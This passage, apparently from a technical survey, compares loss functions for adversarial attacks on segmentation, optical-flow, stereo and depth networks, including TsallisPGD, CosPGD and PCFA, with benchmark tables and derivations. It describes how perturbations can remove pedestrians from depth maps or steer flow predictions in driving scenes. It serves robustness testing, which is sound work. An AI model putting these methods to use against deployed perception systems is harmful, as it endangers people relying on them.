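| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Tsallis, $q=0$ | Tsallis, $q=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.048 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
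| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.014 | Almost 0 |

Masking removes the pixels that are already misclassified but still favours the easiest of the remaining ones. A pixel whose correct class has probability 0.6 contributes a gradient 40 times as large as one at 0.99. Setting $q = -2$ reduces this ratio to about 9, which gives confidently classified pixels more influence on the attack.

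Matyasko and colleagues ran the attack with $q$ held fixed to see whether a single value was enough. These are the accuracies they found for the robust UPerNet on PASCAL VOC.

| $q$ | Peak probability | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 90.0% | 76.4% | 32.3% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 89.7% | 75.1% | 31.6% |
| −1 | 0.67 | 89.3% | 73.9% | 31.5% |
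| 0 | 0.50 | 88.9% | 73.1% | 34.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8% | 73.9% | 38.5% |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 89.0% | 77.4% | 52.4% |

The best value of $q$ falls from 0.5 to −1 as the budget grows. This fits Croce's conjecture, because a low $q$ almost ignores pixels that are already misclassified, while a higher one keeps working to hold them there. The results for $q = 0.5$ are nearly identical to the Jensen-Shannon results in the earlier table. This makes sense because, with two classes, both losses give the most weight to pixels whose true-class probability is about one third. The results seem to depend on how a loss weights the pixels, and hardly at all on its formula.

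TsallisPGD changes $q$ steadily during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues tried six schedules on validation images, starting at −3, −2 or −1 and ending at 0.5 or 1. The schedule from −2 to 1 did best on average, and they used it unchanged for all the final tests. In a 300-iteration attack, the gradient peaks at a true-class probability of 0.75 at the start, 0.5 after about 200 iterations and near zero at the end. Like SegPGD, the attack first concentrates on correctly classified pixels and finishes with nearly ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps the flipped pixels misclassified.

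The final comparison covered 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget. Each of the six attacks ran for 300 iterations from one random start, with the same optimiser. TsallisPGD gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of the 21 cases, and the lowest mIoU in 13. Its average rank for accuracy was 1.38, compared with 2.43 for masked cross-entropy, the next best. Plain cross-entropy averaged 5.95, so it came last almost every time.

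Some of the differences between attacks are too small to judge by rank alone. On the robust UPerNet at 8/255, TsallisPGD left 72.8% accuracy and SegPGD left 73.0%. Matyasko and colleagues don't report the variation between repeated runs, but they report plain cross-entropy twice, once as a competing attack and once as $q = 1$. The two accuracies differ by 0.7 points for this network at 12/255, and by up to 1.6 points for another. A lead of 0.2 points in a single case is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger, although leading in most of 21 cases is better evidence.

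An ensemble can still be a stronger attack than TsallisPGD. When Matyasko and colleagues combined several fixed values of $q$ using SEA's selection method, accuracy at 12/255 fell to 27.2%, compared with 30.7% for a single TsallisPGD run. The combination takes several times as much computation.

### When the choice of loss matters

The robust UPerNet has 92.7% accuracy on clean images. Matyasko and colleagues measured its accuracy under attacks that used the same optimiser and number of iterations.

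| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 89.0% | 77.2% | 53.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% | 74.0% | 38.4% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% | 73.0% | 35.9% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 73.8% | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7% | 72.8% | 30.7% |

At 4/255 the choice of loss hardly matters, and plain cross-entropy does slightly better than the masked version. At 12/255 plain cross-entropy leaves more than half of the pixels correct, while TsallisPGD leaves less than a third. A tester who used only cross-entropy at 12/255 would overstate the model's accuracy under attack by at least 22 points.

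This is largely because the model was trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255. At that budget an attacker can flip few pixels, and any reasonable loss is enough to flip nearly all of those. Even SEA, with 900 iterations, only lowers accuracy to 88.6%. With fewer pixels flipped, the gradient is also less distorted. At 12/255 an attacker can flip most of the pixels, and a cross-entropy attack directs more and more of its effort at those it has already flipped.

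The number of iterations also matters more at 12/255 than at 4/255. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked this network with SegPGD's loss, going from 10 to 300 iterations lowered the mean accuracy from 88.7% to 88.4% at 4/255 and from 58.1% to 35.9% at 12/255.

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that the budget's size relative to the strength of the model's training is what matters, and that 4/255 is not special in itself. They tested two versions of PSPNet at 8/255, both adversarially trained with PGD. Against the version trained with 7-step attacks, 100 iterations of plain PGD left an mIoU of 17.0% and SegPGD left 16.2%. Against the version trained with weaker, 3-step attacks, the figures were 13.9% and 9.7%.

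For undefended models, the choice of loss makes a big difference to the measured accuracy, even at tiny budgets. At a budget of 1/255 on PASCAL VOC, an undefended PSPNet kept 13.2% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.1% under TsallisPGD, though either result would lead a tester to call the model non-robust.

The choice of loss matters more when the tester wants to know how much a defence has helped. At the same budget, a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an older defence, kept 22.7% accuracy under plain cross-entropy, apparently 9.5 points more than the undefended network. Under TsallisPGD it kept 2.3%, about two points more than the undefended network.

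## Choosing the attack loss for per-pixel regression

Plain PGD works poorly on segmentation because cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Flow, disparity and depth models predict continuous values instead of class labels, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them. Whether PGD also works poorly on these models depends on the attack loss and on what the tester counts as damage.

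### What a classification attack assumes

A cross-entropy attack relies on three things. The model gives the correct class a probability, the prediction becomes wrong at the point where another class becomes more probable than the correct one, and raising the loss at a single pixel's prediction moves the prediction toward that point.

An optical flow network outputs two numbers at each pixel and no probabilities, so cross-entropy isn't defined. There is also no point at which the output becomes wrong unless the tester sets a tolerance, such as KITTI's 3 pixels. Raising the error at a pixel within the tolerance brings that pixel closer to exceeding it, but raising the total error may not bring any pixel closer, because the increase can come from pixels that are already past the tolerance.

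Some depth and disparity networks are a partial exception because they predict over bins. PSMNet, a widely used stereo network, scores a list of candidate disparities $d_k$ at each pixel, converts the scores to probabilities $p_k$ and outputs the average:

$$\hat d = \sum_k p_k d_k.$$

If a tester treats the candidate disparities as classes and attacks with cross-entropy, the loss can rise sharply while the predicted disparity barely changes. Suppose the correct disparity is 40 pixels and the attack lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Cross-entropy rises by 2.2 regardless of where the lost probability goes. The output moves by 0.8 pixels if that probability goes to the candidate at 41 pixels, and by 48 pixels if it goes to the candidate at 100.

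### How hard each pixel pulls

For an output with one number per pixel, let $r_i = f_i - y_i$ be the error at pixel $i$. The input gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_x \sum_i \ell(r_i) = \sum_i \ell'(r_i)\,\nabla_x f_i.$$

As in segmentation, the tester controls only the first factor, $\ell'(r_i)$, whose size is the pixel's pull.

The gradient of squared error, $r^2$, with respect to a pixel's prediction has magnitude $2|r|$, so a pixel with an error of 20 gets as much weight as 40 pixels with errors of 0.5 combined. In an untargeted attack this imbalance tends to grow, because a pixel that gets worse also gains influence over the next step. Cross-entropy has a milder version of the problem, since its gradient with respect to the logits levels off as the correct class's probability approaches zero, while the gradient of squared error keeps growing with the error.

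The gradient of absolute error, $|r|$, has magnitude 1 whenever the error is nonzero. The same is true of endpoint error (EPE) for motion vectors, whose gradient with respect to the predicted vector is $r/\|r\|_2$. This gradient has length 1 and points directly away from the true motion.

A bounded loss lets go of pixels that are already far off. One example is the function that Chung and colleagues use to convert depth errors to a scale from 0 to 1, applied here to single pixels:

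$$\ell(r) = 1 - e^{-r^2/\tau}, \qquad |\ell'(r)| = \frac{2|r|}{\tau}\,e^{-r^2/\tau}.$$

The pull is greatest at $|r| = \sqrt{\tau/2}$. Setting $\tau = 18$ puts that peak at an error of 3 pixels.

| Error in pixels | Squared error | Absolute error or EPE | Bounded loss, $\tau = 18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | Almost 0 |

As with the segmentation losses, only comparisons within a column matter. Under the bounded loss, a pixel's influence on the gradient grows again if its error falls from 6 toward 3, so the attack can keep the error above the tolerance. The weakness of this loss is that a pixel with an error of 0.5 has only about a quarter of the influence of one with an error of 3, so the attack is slow to start changing accurate predictions.

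In a targeted attack, $r$ is the distance to the target and the attack lowers the loss. Squared error then gives the most weight to the pixels furthest from the target, which is often what the tester wants. A bounded loss gives those pixels almost no weight.

### Why the damage still concentrates

The gradient of absolute error with respect to the prediction has the same magnitude at every location, but an attack still damages some predictions more than others because the network responds more strongly in some places. Suppose that brightening one input value by one grey level moves the predicted motion by 3 pixels at one location and by 0.1 pixels at another. The first location then contributes 30 times as much to the loss gradient for that input value.

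For a small perturbation $\delta$, the prediction changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. When the reference is the clean prediction, the total squared error is then about $\|J\delta\|_2^2$, with gradient $2J^\top J\delta$. With large steps under an L2 budget, PGD behaves much like power iteration, the standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. It converges to the perturbation that produces the largest total change in the prediction, even if all of that change is in one corner of the image.

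Published attacks show this kind of concentration. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* attacked the flow network RAFT using EPE as the loss, and the perturbations fell mostly on the main object in the scene. Schrodi and colleagues moved an adversarial patch around the image and found that the damage depended heavily on the image and the patch's position. The damage could be severe in regions with large motion, such as fast-moving objects, even for RAFT and PWC-Net, which otherwise resisted the patches fairly well.

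Gradients from different pixels can also cancel, because one input value affects the predictions at many pixels. According to Schrodi and colleagues, each feature that RAFT uses to match the two frames depends on a region of 106 by 106 input pixels, and in PWC-Net the region is 631 by 631. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have errors of +0.5 and −0.5, and brightening a shared input value would shift both predictions to the right by the same amount. The gradients of the absolute error with respect to the two predictions are +1 and −1, so they cancel and PGD does not change the input value. Yet shifting both predictions by 10 pixels would raise the average error from 0.5 to 10.

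The attack can push even a single pixel's prediction in the wrong direction. Suppose a depth model has a range of 80 metres and places an object at 9.9 metres when the true distance is 10. The gradient of the error pushes the prediction closer to the camera, where the error can never exceed 10 metres. Pushing it away could produce an error of 70 metres, but the attack would first have to lower the loss to zero. A random start puts some predictions on the other side of the true value. The tester can also run targeted attacks in both directions and keep the worse result. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, the paper that introduced PCFA, argues more generally that targeted attacks can replace an untargeted one if the tester tries enough targets.

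### Does PGD fail on regression?

Agnihotri and colleagues argue in their CosPGD paper that PGD's summed loss ignores how the damage is spread across pixels. This criticism is sound for cross-entropy attacks on segmentation, but for regression it holds only under some definitions of damage.

If the tester measures damage by mean EPE, and PGD maximises mean EPE over the same pixels against the same reference, the loss and the damage score are the same number. The damage may be very uneven, but that score doesn't penalise unevenness. PGD can still stop at a poor local maximum, which is a failure of optimisation that more iterations, restarts or a better optimiser may fix. Maximising the loss on each image also maximises the average over the test set, because the mean, unlike mIoU, separates into one term per image.

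The loss no longer matches the score when damage is measured by coverage, the number of pixels the attack spoils. *Test-Time Defense* reports both kinds of score for PSMNet on driving scenes, under a one-step attack and an iterated attack that the paper treats as a special case of PGD. The outlier rates below use KITTI's thresholds of 3 pixels and 5%.

| Budget in grey levels | Mean error, one step | Mean error, iterated | Outlier rate, one step | Outlier rate, iterated |
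|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| 1.3 | 5.1 | 64.0 | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| 2.6 | 8.5 | 131.7 | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| 5.1 | 14.8 | 161.7 | 97.3% | 99.99% |

With perturbations limited to half a grey level, iterating the attack more than doubled the mean error but spoiled only about 1% more of the pixels. The root-mean-square error rose from 3.5 to 17.0, so the extra damage was concentrated in a minority of pixels.

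The choice of score also changes how good a defence looks. The paper's defence averages a network's internal features over several slightly shifted copies of the image. Against the iterated attack at 5.1 grey levels, it cut the mean error by about half, from 161.7 to 77.6 pixels. But the outlier rate fell only from 99.99% to 96.1%, so the predictions were still useless almost everywhere.

To attack coverage, the tester needs a loss that rewards crossing the tolerance. The outlier count itself won't work, for the same reason that a count of flipped labels doesn't. A smooth step does work, for example

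$$\ell(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(|r|-3)/s}},$$

where $s$ sets how gradual the step is. Its pull peaks at an error of 3 pixels and fades on both sides. When damage means error in one region, the tester can average the loss over that region alone. In a whole-image mean, a pedestrian covering 1% of the pixels has only 1% of the weight. When damage means a particular false output, the attack should lower the distance to that output. All of these changes leave PGD itself alone. An attack that maximises mean EPE still gives a valid outlier rate, but a better-matched loss might have produced a higher one.

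Patch attacks on optical flow suggest how much a mismatched loss can weaken an attack. Schrodi and colleagues made patches with an existing method that minimises the cosine similarity between the attacked and unattacked flow, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. They scored the patches by EPE, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. For comparison, they drew a patch of black and white stripes by hand, without optimisation. Both patches were 102 pixels wide, and the table gives the mean EPE with each at its most damaging position.

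| Network | No patch | Optimised patch | Hand-drawn stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.5 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| FlowNetS | 14.3 | 17.4 | 20.1 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 21.6 |
| PWC-Net | 12.6 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 5.9 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

On FlowNet2, the stripes added almost five times as much error as the optimised patch. The difference between the loss and the score is probably not the only reason, because the optimisation also averaged over random positions, while the score uses the worst position.

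### Where the gradient vanishes or breaks

One common failure in regression attacks occurs when the tester uses the clean prediction as the reference and starts at the clean image. Every error is then zero. The gradient of squared error is also zero, and software libraries usually return zero for the slope of absolute error. Because PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, the image never changes and the model appears perfectly robust.

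A random start solves this because the perturbed prediction already differs slightly from the clean one. *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) offers two attacks for stereo models, BIM with a clean start and PGD with a random start. The clean start is safe there because *DispBench* measures untargeted attacks against the ground truth, which a real model's prediction almost never matches exactly.

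The flow experiments in *Test-Time Defense* show how easily the problem arises. They use DAVIS, a video dataset without true motion vectors, so the clean prediction serves as the reference. The attack on RAFT perturbs the first frame by up to 10/256, or about ten grey levels, using 10 PGD steps that each move a quarter of the budget, which is enough to cross the whole ball. The loss and the score agree because both are EPE against the same reference. But the paper's formula for its one-step attack takes the gradient at the clean frames, where the loss is zero, so a tester who copied the formula literally could end up with no attack. The reported one-step attacks did cause damage, so the code presumably departs from the formula, perhaps by adding noise first.

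The square root in EPE causes a related problem at zero error, where the direction $r/\|r\|_2$ is zero divided by zero. In a targeted attack, this happens when a pixel reaches its target exactly. A direct implementation can return an undefined value there, and one such pixel can make the gradient undefined for every input value. The PCFA paper reports that this was rarely a problem, because small budgets prevent a perfect match. Replacing the length with $\sqrt{\|r\|_2^2 + \eta^2}$, for a small constant $\eta$, avoids the problem. With $\eta = 0.001$, the gradient with respect to $r$ has magnitude zero at zero error and 0.995 at an error of 0.01 pixels.

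When ground truth is sparse, the attack loss needs a mask that excludes pixels without a measurement. Laser scanners don't measure every pixel, and datasets often store a zero where there is no measurement. If the tester forgets to exclude those pixels, a correct prediction of 30 counts as an error of 30. Under squared error, the gradient at such a pixel is 30 times as large as for a real error of 1, so most of the attack goes toward increasing errors that don't exist. Chung and colleagues use the same kind of mask when they average one of their depth losses over only the measured pixels. With the mask, however, changing the predictions for unlabelled objects, such as the pedestrians in KITTI, doesn't increase the attack loss.

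The model's output can also saturate. Suppose a model like PSMNet splits its probability between two candidate disparities 60 pixels apart, with probability $p$ on the wrong one. The output changes with the difference between their scores at a rate of $60\,p(1-p)$, which is 15 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.6 when $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. The network therefore acts like a bounded loss. Even under absolute error, a pixel contributes little gradient when the model is confident in the correct candidate or has switched almost entirely to the wrong one.

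PSMNet's errors at the largest budget appear to have saturated. The mean error was 161.7 pixels and the root-mean-square error was 162.6, and the two can be that close only if nearly all errors are about the same size. In PSMNet's usual configuration the largest candidate disparity is 191 pixels, and most true disparities in driving scenes are a few tens of pixels, so the attack had probably pushed almost every prediction close to the upper limit. A larger budget could hardly raise the error further. If the curve of error against budget flattens at that height, the flattening reflects the model's limited output range rather than robustness to the attack.

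Many evaluations also clamp predicted depth to a fixed range, such as 0 to 80 metres. The clamp's gradient is zero outside this range, so the tester should compute the attack loss before clamping and clamp only for scoring.

Finally, some depth losses are blind to overall scale. Let $D_i = \log \hat z_i - \log z_i$ be the error in log depth, with mean $\bar D$ over $N$ pixels. A common training loss for monocular depth and its derivative are

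$$L = \frac1N \sum_i D_i^2 - \lambda \bar D^{\,2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_i} = \frac2N\big(D_i - \lambda \bar D\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, doubling every predicted depth leaves the loss unchanged, so an attack can't raise the loss by scaling all the depths together. It instead pushes predictions up at pixels with above-average errors and down at pixels with below-average errors. Doubling every predicted depth would put a car in serious danger, so this is a poor attack loss for a model that predicts metres. It suits a model that predicts depth only up to an unknown scale, because the usual score also ignores scale.

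### PCFA

PCFA attacks optical flow models by moving the predicted flow toward a target field $f^t$. It solves nearly the same problem as targeted PGD under an L2 budget, but it handles the constraints differently and uses another optimiser.

Instead of projecting back into the ball, PCFA adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\check f, f^t) + \mu \max\!\big(0,\ \|\delta\|_2^2 - \hat\varepsilon^2\big),$$

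where $\check f$ is the flow under attack, $\delta$ contains the perturbations of both frames and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the total L2 budget. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows outside it. With a large enough $\mu$, leaving the ball costs more than it gains. Most of the PCFA experiments set $\mu$ to 500,000 and run 20 steps of L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. Unlike projection, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the result is within the budget, so a tester who uses one should check the final norm.

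PCFA can also keep colours valid without clipping. It writes each attacked colour value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and optimises $w$. However, the colour changes with $w$ at a rate of $2x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the current colour value. This rate is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 at a value of 0.01, so nearly black and nearly white pixels change slowly.

The PCFA paper compared three losses on RAFT, using KITTI frames, a target of zero motion and a typical change of 0.5% of the colour range. The table gives the mean endpoint error (EPE) between the attacked flow and the target, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Before the attack, this error was 32.4 pixels.

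| Loss | With clipping | With the change of variables |
|---|---|---|
| EPE | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| Squared error | 10.51 | 7.46 |
| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 32.37 |

EPE worked best as the attack loss, even though its derivative is undefined at zero. The score is also EPE, so the result fits the argument that the loss should agree with the score, but it doesn't show that EPE would work best under another score. The choice of loss mattered much more than the method of keeping colours valid.

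When the target was zero motion, cosine similarity did nothing, because a zero vector has no direction. When the target was the original motion reversed, the prediction started about 65 pixels from the target, and the cosine attack with clipping doubled that distance to 129 pixels. The EPE attack ended 22 pixels away. The cosine loss doesn't limit the length of the vectors, so they can grow while the attack turns them. Its gradient is also proportional to the sine of the angle between prediction and target, divided by the predicted length. On the clean image, every vector points exactly away from its reversed target, so the gradient starts at zero there too.

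The failed cosine attack still moved the flow by an average of 81 pixels from the clean prediction, so a large change doesn't show that a targeted attack worked.

A zero-motion target creates the opposite problem by limiting how much the attack can change the prediction. Under squared error with clipping, the prediction moved by 23.0 pixels and ended 10.5 from the target. The sum, 33.5, is barely more than the starting distance of 32.4 pixels, so the attack moved the vectors almost straight toward zero. The attack is finished once they reach zero, so the change can't grow much beyond the length of the original motion. A network that predicts larger motions can therefore look less robust under this test simply because its vectors start farther from zero.

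PCFA got closer to the zero-motion target than iterated FGSM on all five networks and at every perturbation size tested. At the larger sizes, iterated FGSM changed the flow by about as much as PCFA but didn't reproduce the target. This comparison isn't strong evidence against PGD, because the FGSM version took 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so an input value could reach the limit only if its gradient never changed sign. A better-tuned PGD attack might have come closer to the target.

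With a typical change of 5% of the colour range, PCFA erased nearly all of the predicted motion. With 10%, it could make the networks output something close to the true motion of an unrelated film scene. Schrodi and colleagues likewise concluded that a white-box attack can steer flow networks toward any desired output.

*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) later tested 57 trained flow models under nine attacks. As in the PCFA tests, the models with the best benchmark accuracy were not reliable.

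### Attacks on monocular depth

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, show what can go wrong when a segmentation attack is applied to regression. They started with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which pushes each pixel's prediction away from its original label and toward a target label at the same time. In segmentation, the two loss terms reinforce each other because the class probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the original class's probability raises the total probability of the other classes.

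Depth has no such limit. Suppose the model predicts 20 metres and the attacker wants 22. With squared errors, pulling toward 22 while pushing away from 20 means minimising

$$(\hat z - 22)^2 - (\hat z - 20)^2 = 84 - 4\hat z.$$

This loss keeps falling as $\hat z$ grows, so the attack moves past 22 and keeps going. With absolute errors, the gradients of the two terms cancel exactly beyond 22, so nothing corrects an overshoot. In the experiments, DAG consistently ended further from the target than an attack with only the pulling term.

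That simpler attack minimizes the absolute difference between the predicted and target depths, divided by the target depth. An error at a target depth of 5 metres therefore counts ten times as much as the same error at 50 metres. Wong and colleagues also used this quantity as their score, so the attack optimized what they measured. They ran 500 steps with the raw gradient, clipping the perturbation to an L∞ budget. They could start from a zero perturbation because the target already differed from the clean prediction.

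Attacks on Monodepth2, a depth network trained on KITTI, could make the whole scene appear 10% closer or farther. With a budget of about five grey levels, the predictions ended within about 0.5% of the intended depths, and with half a grey level they ended about 3% away. Changing the layout was harder. Attempts to flip the predicted scene upside down left an error of about 15% even at the larger budget, apparently because the network has learned to expect near surfaces at the bottom of the image. When given upside-down photographs, it still predicted that the sky was nearby and the road far away.

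Regions of an image differ in how sensitive they are to attack. Wong and colleagues tried to move one category of object by 10% while leaving everything else in place. The remaining error was about 1% for vehicles and vegetation and about 6% for people and traffic signs, compared with roughly 10% without an attack. The loss was the same in each case, so the difference comes from the network and the scene. They suggest that the network relies on context from the whole image, which makes it hard to change one part without affecting others.

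They tested this by restricting where the perturbation could go. To remove a cyclist or pedestrian from the depth map, they replaced the person's depth in the target with values interpolated from the surroundings. When the perturbation could cover the whole image, the attack removed the person completely in their examples. When it was confined to the person's own pixels, the attack removed some people and only the outer parts of others. When it could go anywhere except those pixels, the attack still removed parts of the person. Confining the *perturbation* to a region therefore weakens the attack, and is very different from averaging the *loss* over that region.

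The more recent *Test-Time Defense* attacked two larger depth models, both built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. It used indoor photographs and 10-step PGD at 8/255 to increase the absolute difference between predicted and true depth. On the smaller model, the mean relative error rose by about two thirds, from 0.100 to 0.168, while a score that squares each error before dividing by depth rose sixfold, from 0.061 to 0.383. The loss didn't favour large errors, because the gradient of absolute error with respect to the prediction has the same size at every pixel, but a minority of pixels or images evidently ended up with very large ones.

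Measured by mean relative error, the DINOv2 models were surprisingly robust for undefended networks at 8/255. This may be partly because the attack was weak, since it used one loss and only 10 steps. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) gives a reason for caution about this result. It reports that large models like VGGT, which reconstructs a 3D scene from several photographs, resist naive perturbations, and it links this resistance to their size. But it finds severe vulnerabilities in VGGT when a separately trained network generates perturbations that are consistent across the views.

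## CosPGD and weighting the loss pixel by pixel

Unlike regression models, segmentation models output probabilities, so the two kinds of model need different attack losses. CosPGD, which Agnihotri and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, is designed to improve both losses with a single rule. It multiplies the usual loss at each pixel by a weight that depends on how well the prediction there matches the reference. The rule makes good sense for segmentation, but its results for regression are mixed, partly for reasons visible in the formula.

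### How the weight works

Let $f_i$ be the vector of outputs at pixel $i$, with one entry per channel, and let $S$ be the softmax function. CosPGD turns the prediction into a vector of positive numbers that sum to 1, does the same for the reference, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$w_i = \frac{S(f_i)\cdot \bar y_i}{\|S(f_i)\|_2\,\|\bar y_i\|_2}.$$

In segmentation, $\bar y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. In regression, $\bar y_i = S(y_i)$, the softmax of the true values. No entry is negative, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. The attack is then

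$$\text{untargeted: raise } \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad \text{targeted: lower } \sum_i (1-w_i)\,\ell_i.$$

In an untargeted attack, CosPGD gives the most weight to pixels that still match the reference. In a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's target, and pixels that don't match it yet get the most weight. The random start, the steps and the projection are the same as in PGD. The weights come from the forward pass that PGD needs anyway, so they add almost no computation.

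For segmentation, the weight simplifies to $p/\|\mathbf p\|_2$, where $\mathbf p$ contains the class probabilities at the pixel and $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The table shows how this weight changes a pixel's influence on the attack, measured by the gradient norm for two classes.

| Probability of the correct class | Weight | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
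| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.014 |

With two classes, a pixel has the same influence on the attack whether its correct class has probability p or 1 − p. A pixel that the attack has pushed down to 0.1 has as much influence as one still at 0.9, whereas under cross-entropy it has nine times as much. With more classes, the weight also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. If the correct class has a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.11 when a single wrong class has the rest and 0.45 when 20 wrong classes share it equally. CosPGD therefore keeps working on pixels where the probability is spread over many classes.

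Agnihotri and colleagues released CosPGD as a Python package. One of its functions takes the predictions, the labels and a loss that the tester has already computed, and applies the weights. The `one_hot` switch must be on for segmentation and off for regression. Many loss functions average over pixels by default, and if the tester passes in that average instead of the per-pixel losses, every weight multiplies the same number. With the weights held fixed, the gradient then points in the same direction as PGD's, so the attack is plain PGD.

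### The case for a smooth weight

Agnihotri and colleagues want to fool the network at as many pixels as possible, so their attack should concentrate on pixels where the network is more correct and put less weight on those where it is already sufficiently wrong. SegPGD does this too, but they argue that its abrupt changes of weight make the gradient unsteady and slow the attack's progress.

If the predicted probability of a pixel's true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class task, SegPGD cuts the pixel's weight by two thirds when the attack is halfway through, whereas CosPGD lowers it only from 0.72 to 0.69.

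The CosPGD paper tracked the input gradients during attacks on DeepLabV3, using PASCAL VOC images. The gradient values changed more between iterations under PGD than under CosPGD, and under SegPGD the changes kept growing. The gradient's direction also changed less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD.

The second of these measurements matters more, because under an L∞ budget each step depends on the gradient's sign and not its size. If the sign keeps flipping, each step undoes the previous one. But a steady direction helps only if it is a good one, and an attack stuck on the wrong pixels could be just as steady.

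They also argue that CosPGD attacks the image more evenly. In the DeepLabV3 examples where PGD left one region correctly labelled, SegPGD also left it correct after 40 iterations, but CosPGD changed it to a third class. This can happen because CosPGD gives pixels weights close to zero once they are wrong, so the one correct region has most of the influence on the loss. SegPGD weights correct and wrong pixels almost equally by the end of a run, when this region is the only one left to attack.

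CosPGD's weighting balances the attack between correct and incorrect pixels, and only indirectly across the image. The weight doesn't depend on where a pixel is, so CosPGD treats a hundred scattered correct pixels the same as a hundred in one block.

Agnihotri and colleagues also used CosPGD for adversarial training. A UNet, a common segmentation architecture, still predicted reasonable masks after 100 attack iterations when trained with CosPGD, but did much worse under both attacks when trained with SegPGD. These results are example images, and they don't show how either network would do against a stronger attack. Croce and colleagues found that a stronger attack made a large difference for DDC-AT, the older defence. At a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 3.9% under SegPGD and 7.1% under CosPGD, but only 0.2% under their ensemble of attacks.

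### Does the gradient flow through the weight?

The weight depends on the prediction, so it changes when the input changes. An implementation can either treat it as a fixed number at each iteration or differentiate it along with the loss. For an untargeted attack, the two gradients are

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_x \ell_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \big(w_i\,\nabla_x \ell_i + \ell_i\,\nabla_x w_i\big).$$

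The extra term works against the attack. Making a pixel more wrong raises its loss but lowers its weight, so their product can fall. With two classes, $w\ell$ is 0.10 for a correct pixel at $p = 0.9$, peaks at about 0.51 near $p = 0.41$, and falls to 0.05 at $p = 0.01$. An attack that maximised the product would pull thoroughly misclassified pixels back toward the decision boundary.

The problem gets worse with more classes. For PASCAL VOC, which has 21 classes counting the background, the product of the cosine similarity and the cross-entropy loss is largest, at about 1.2, when the correct class has a probability of 0.19 and the other 20 have about 0.04 each. The pixel is still correctly classified at that point, so an optimiser that perfectly maximised the product at every pixel would leave every label right.

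With a fixed weight, the gradient always lowers the correct class's probability, and the weight only determines how much each pixel contributes to the gradient.

The abstract by Agnihotri and colleagues describes the scaling as smooth and "fully differentiable", which could suggest that gradients should pass through it. The package's documentation doesn't say whether they do. The segmentation results are a fairly strong hint that the weight is treated as a constant when the gradient is computed, since it is hard to see how an attack that differentiated through the weight could make a model misclassify most of an image. If so, the smoothness helps because the weight changes continuously instead of jumping between iterations, and it doesn't matter whether the weight has a derivative.

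A PyTorch implementation of the attack has to call `detach()` on the weight to hold it fixed. A single test pixel is enough to check whether an existing implementation does this correctly. If the correct class has a probability of 0.01 and one wrong class has the rest, the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to the correct class's score is negative when the weight is fixed and positive when the gradient flows through the weight.

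### What softmax does to a motion vector

In regression, the softmax acts on values that are not class scores. The following analysis of optical flow is derived from the published formula rather than from experiments.

Let the predicted motion be $(u, v)$, with $u$ horizontal and $v$ vertical. The softmax of two numbers depends only on their difference:

$$S(u,v) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-v)}},\; \frac{1}{1+e^{\,u-v}}\right).$$

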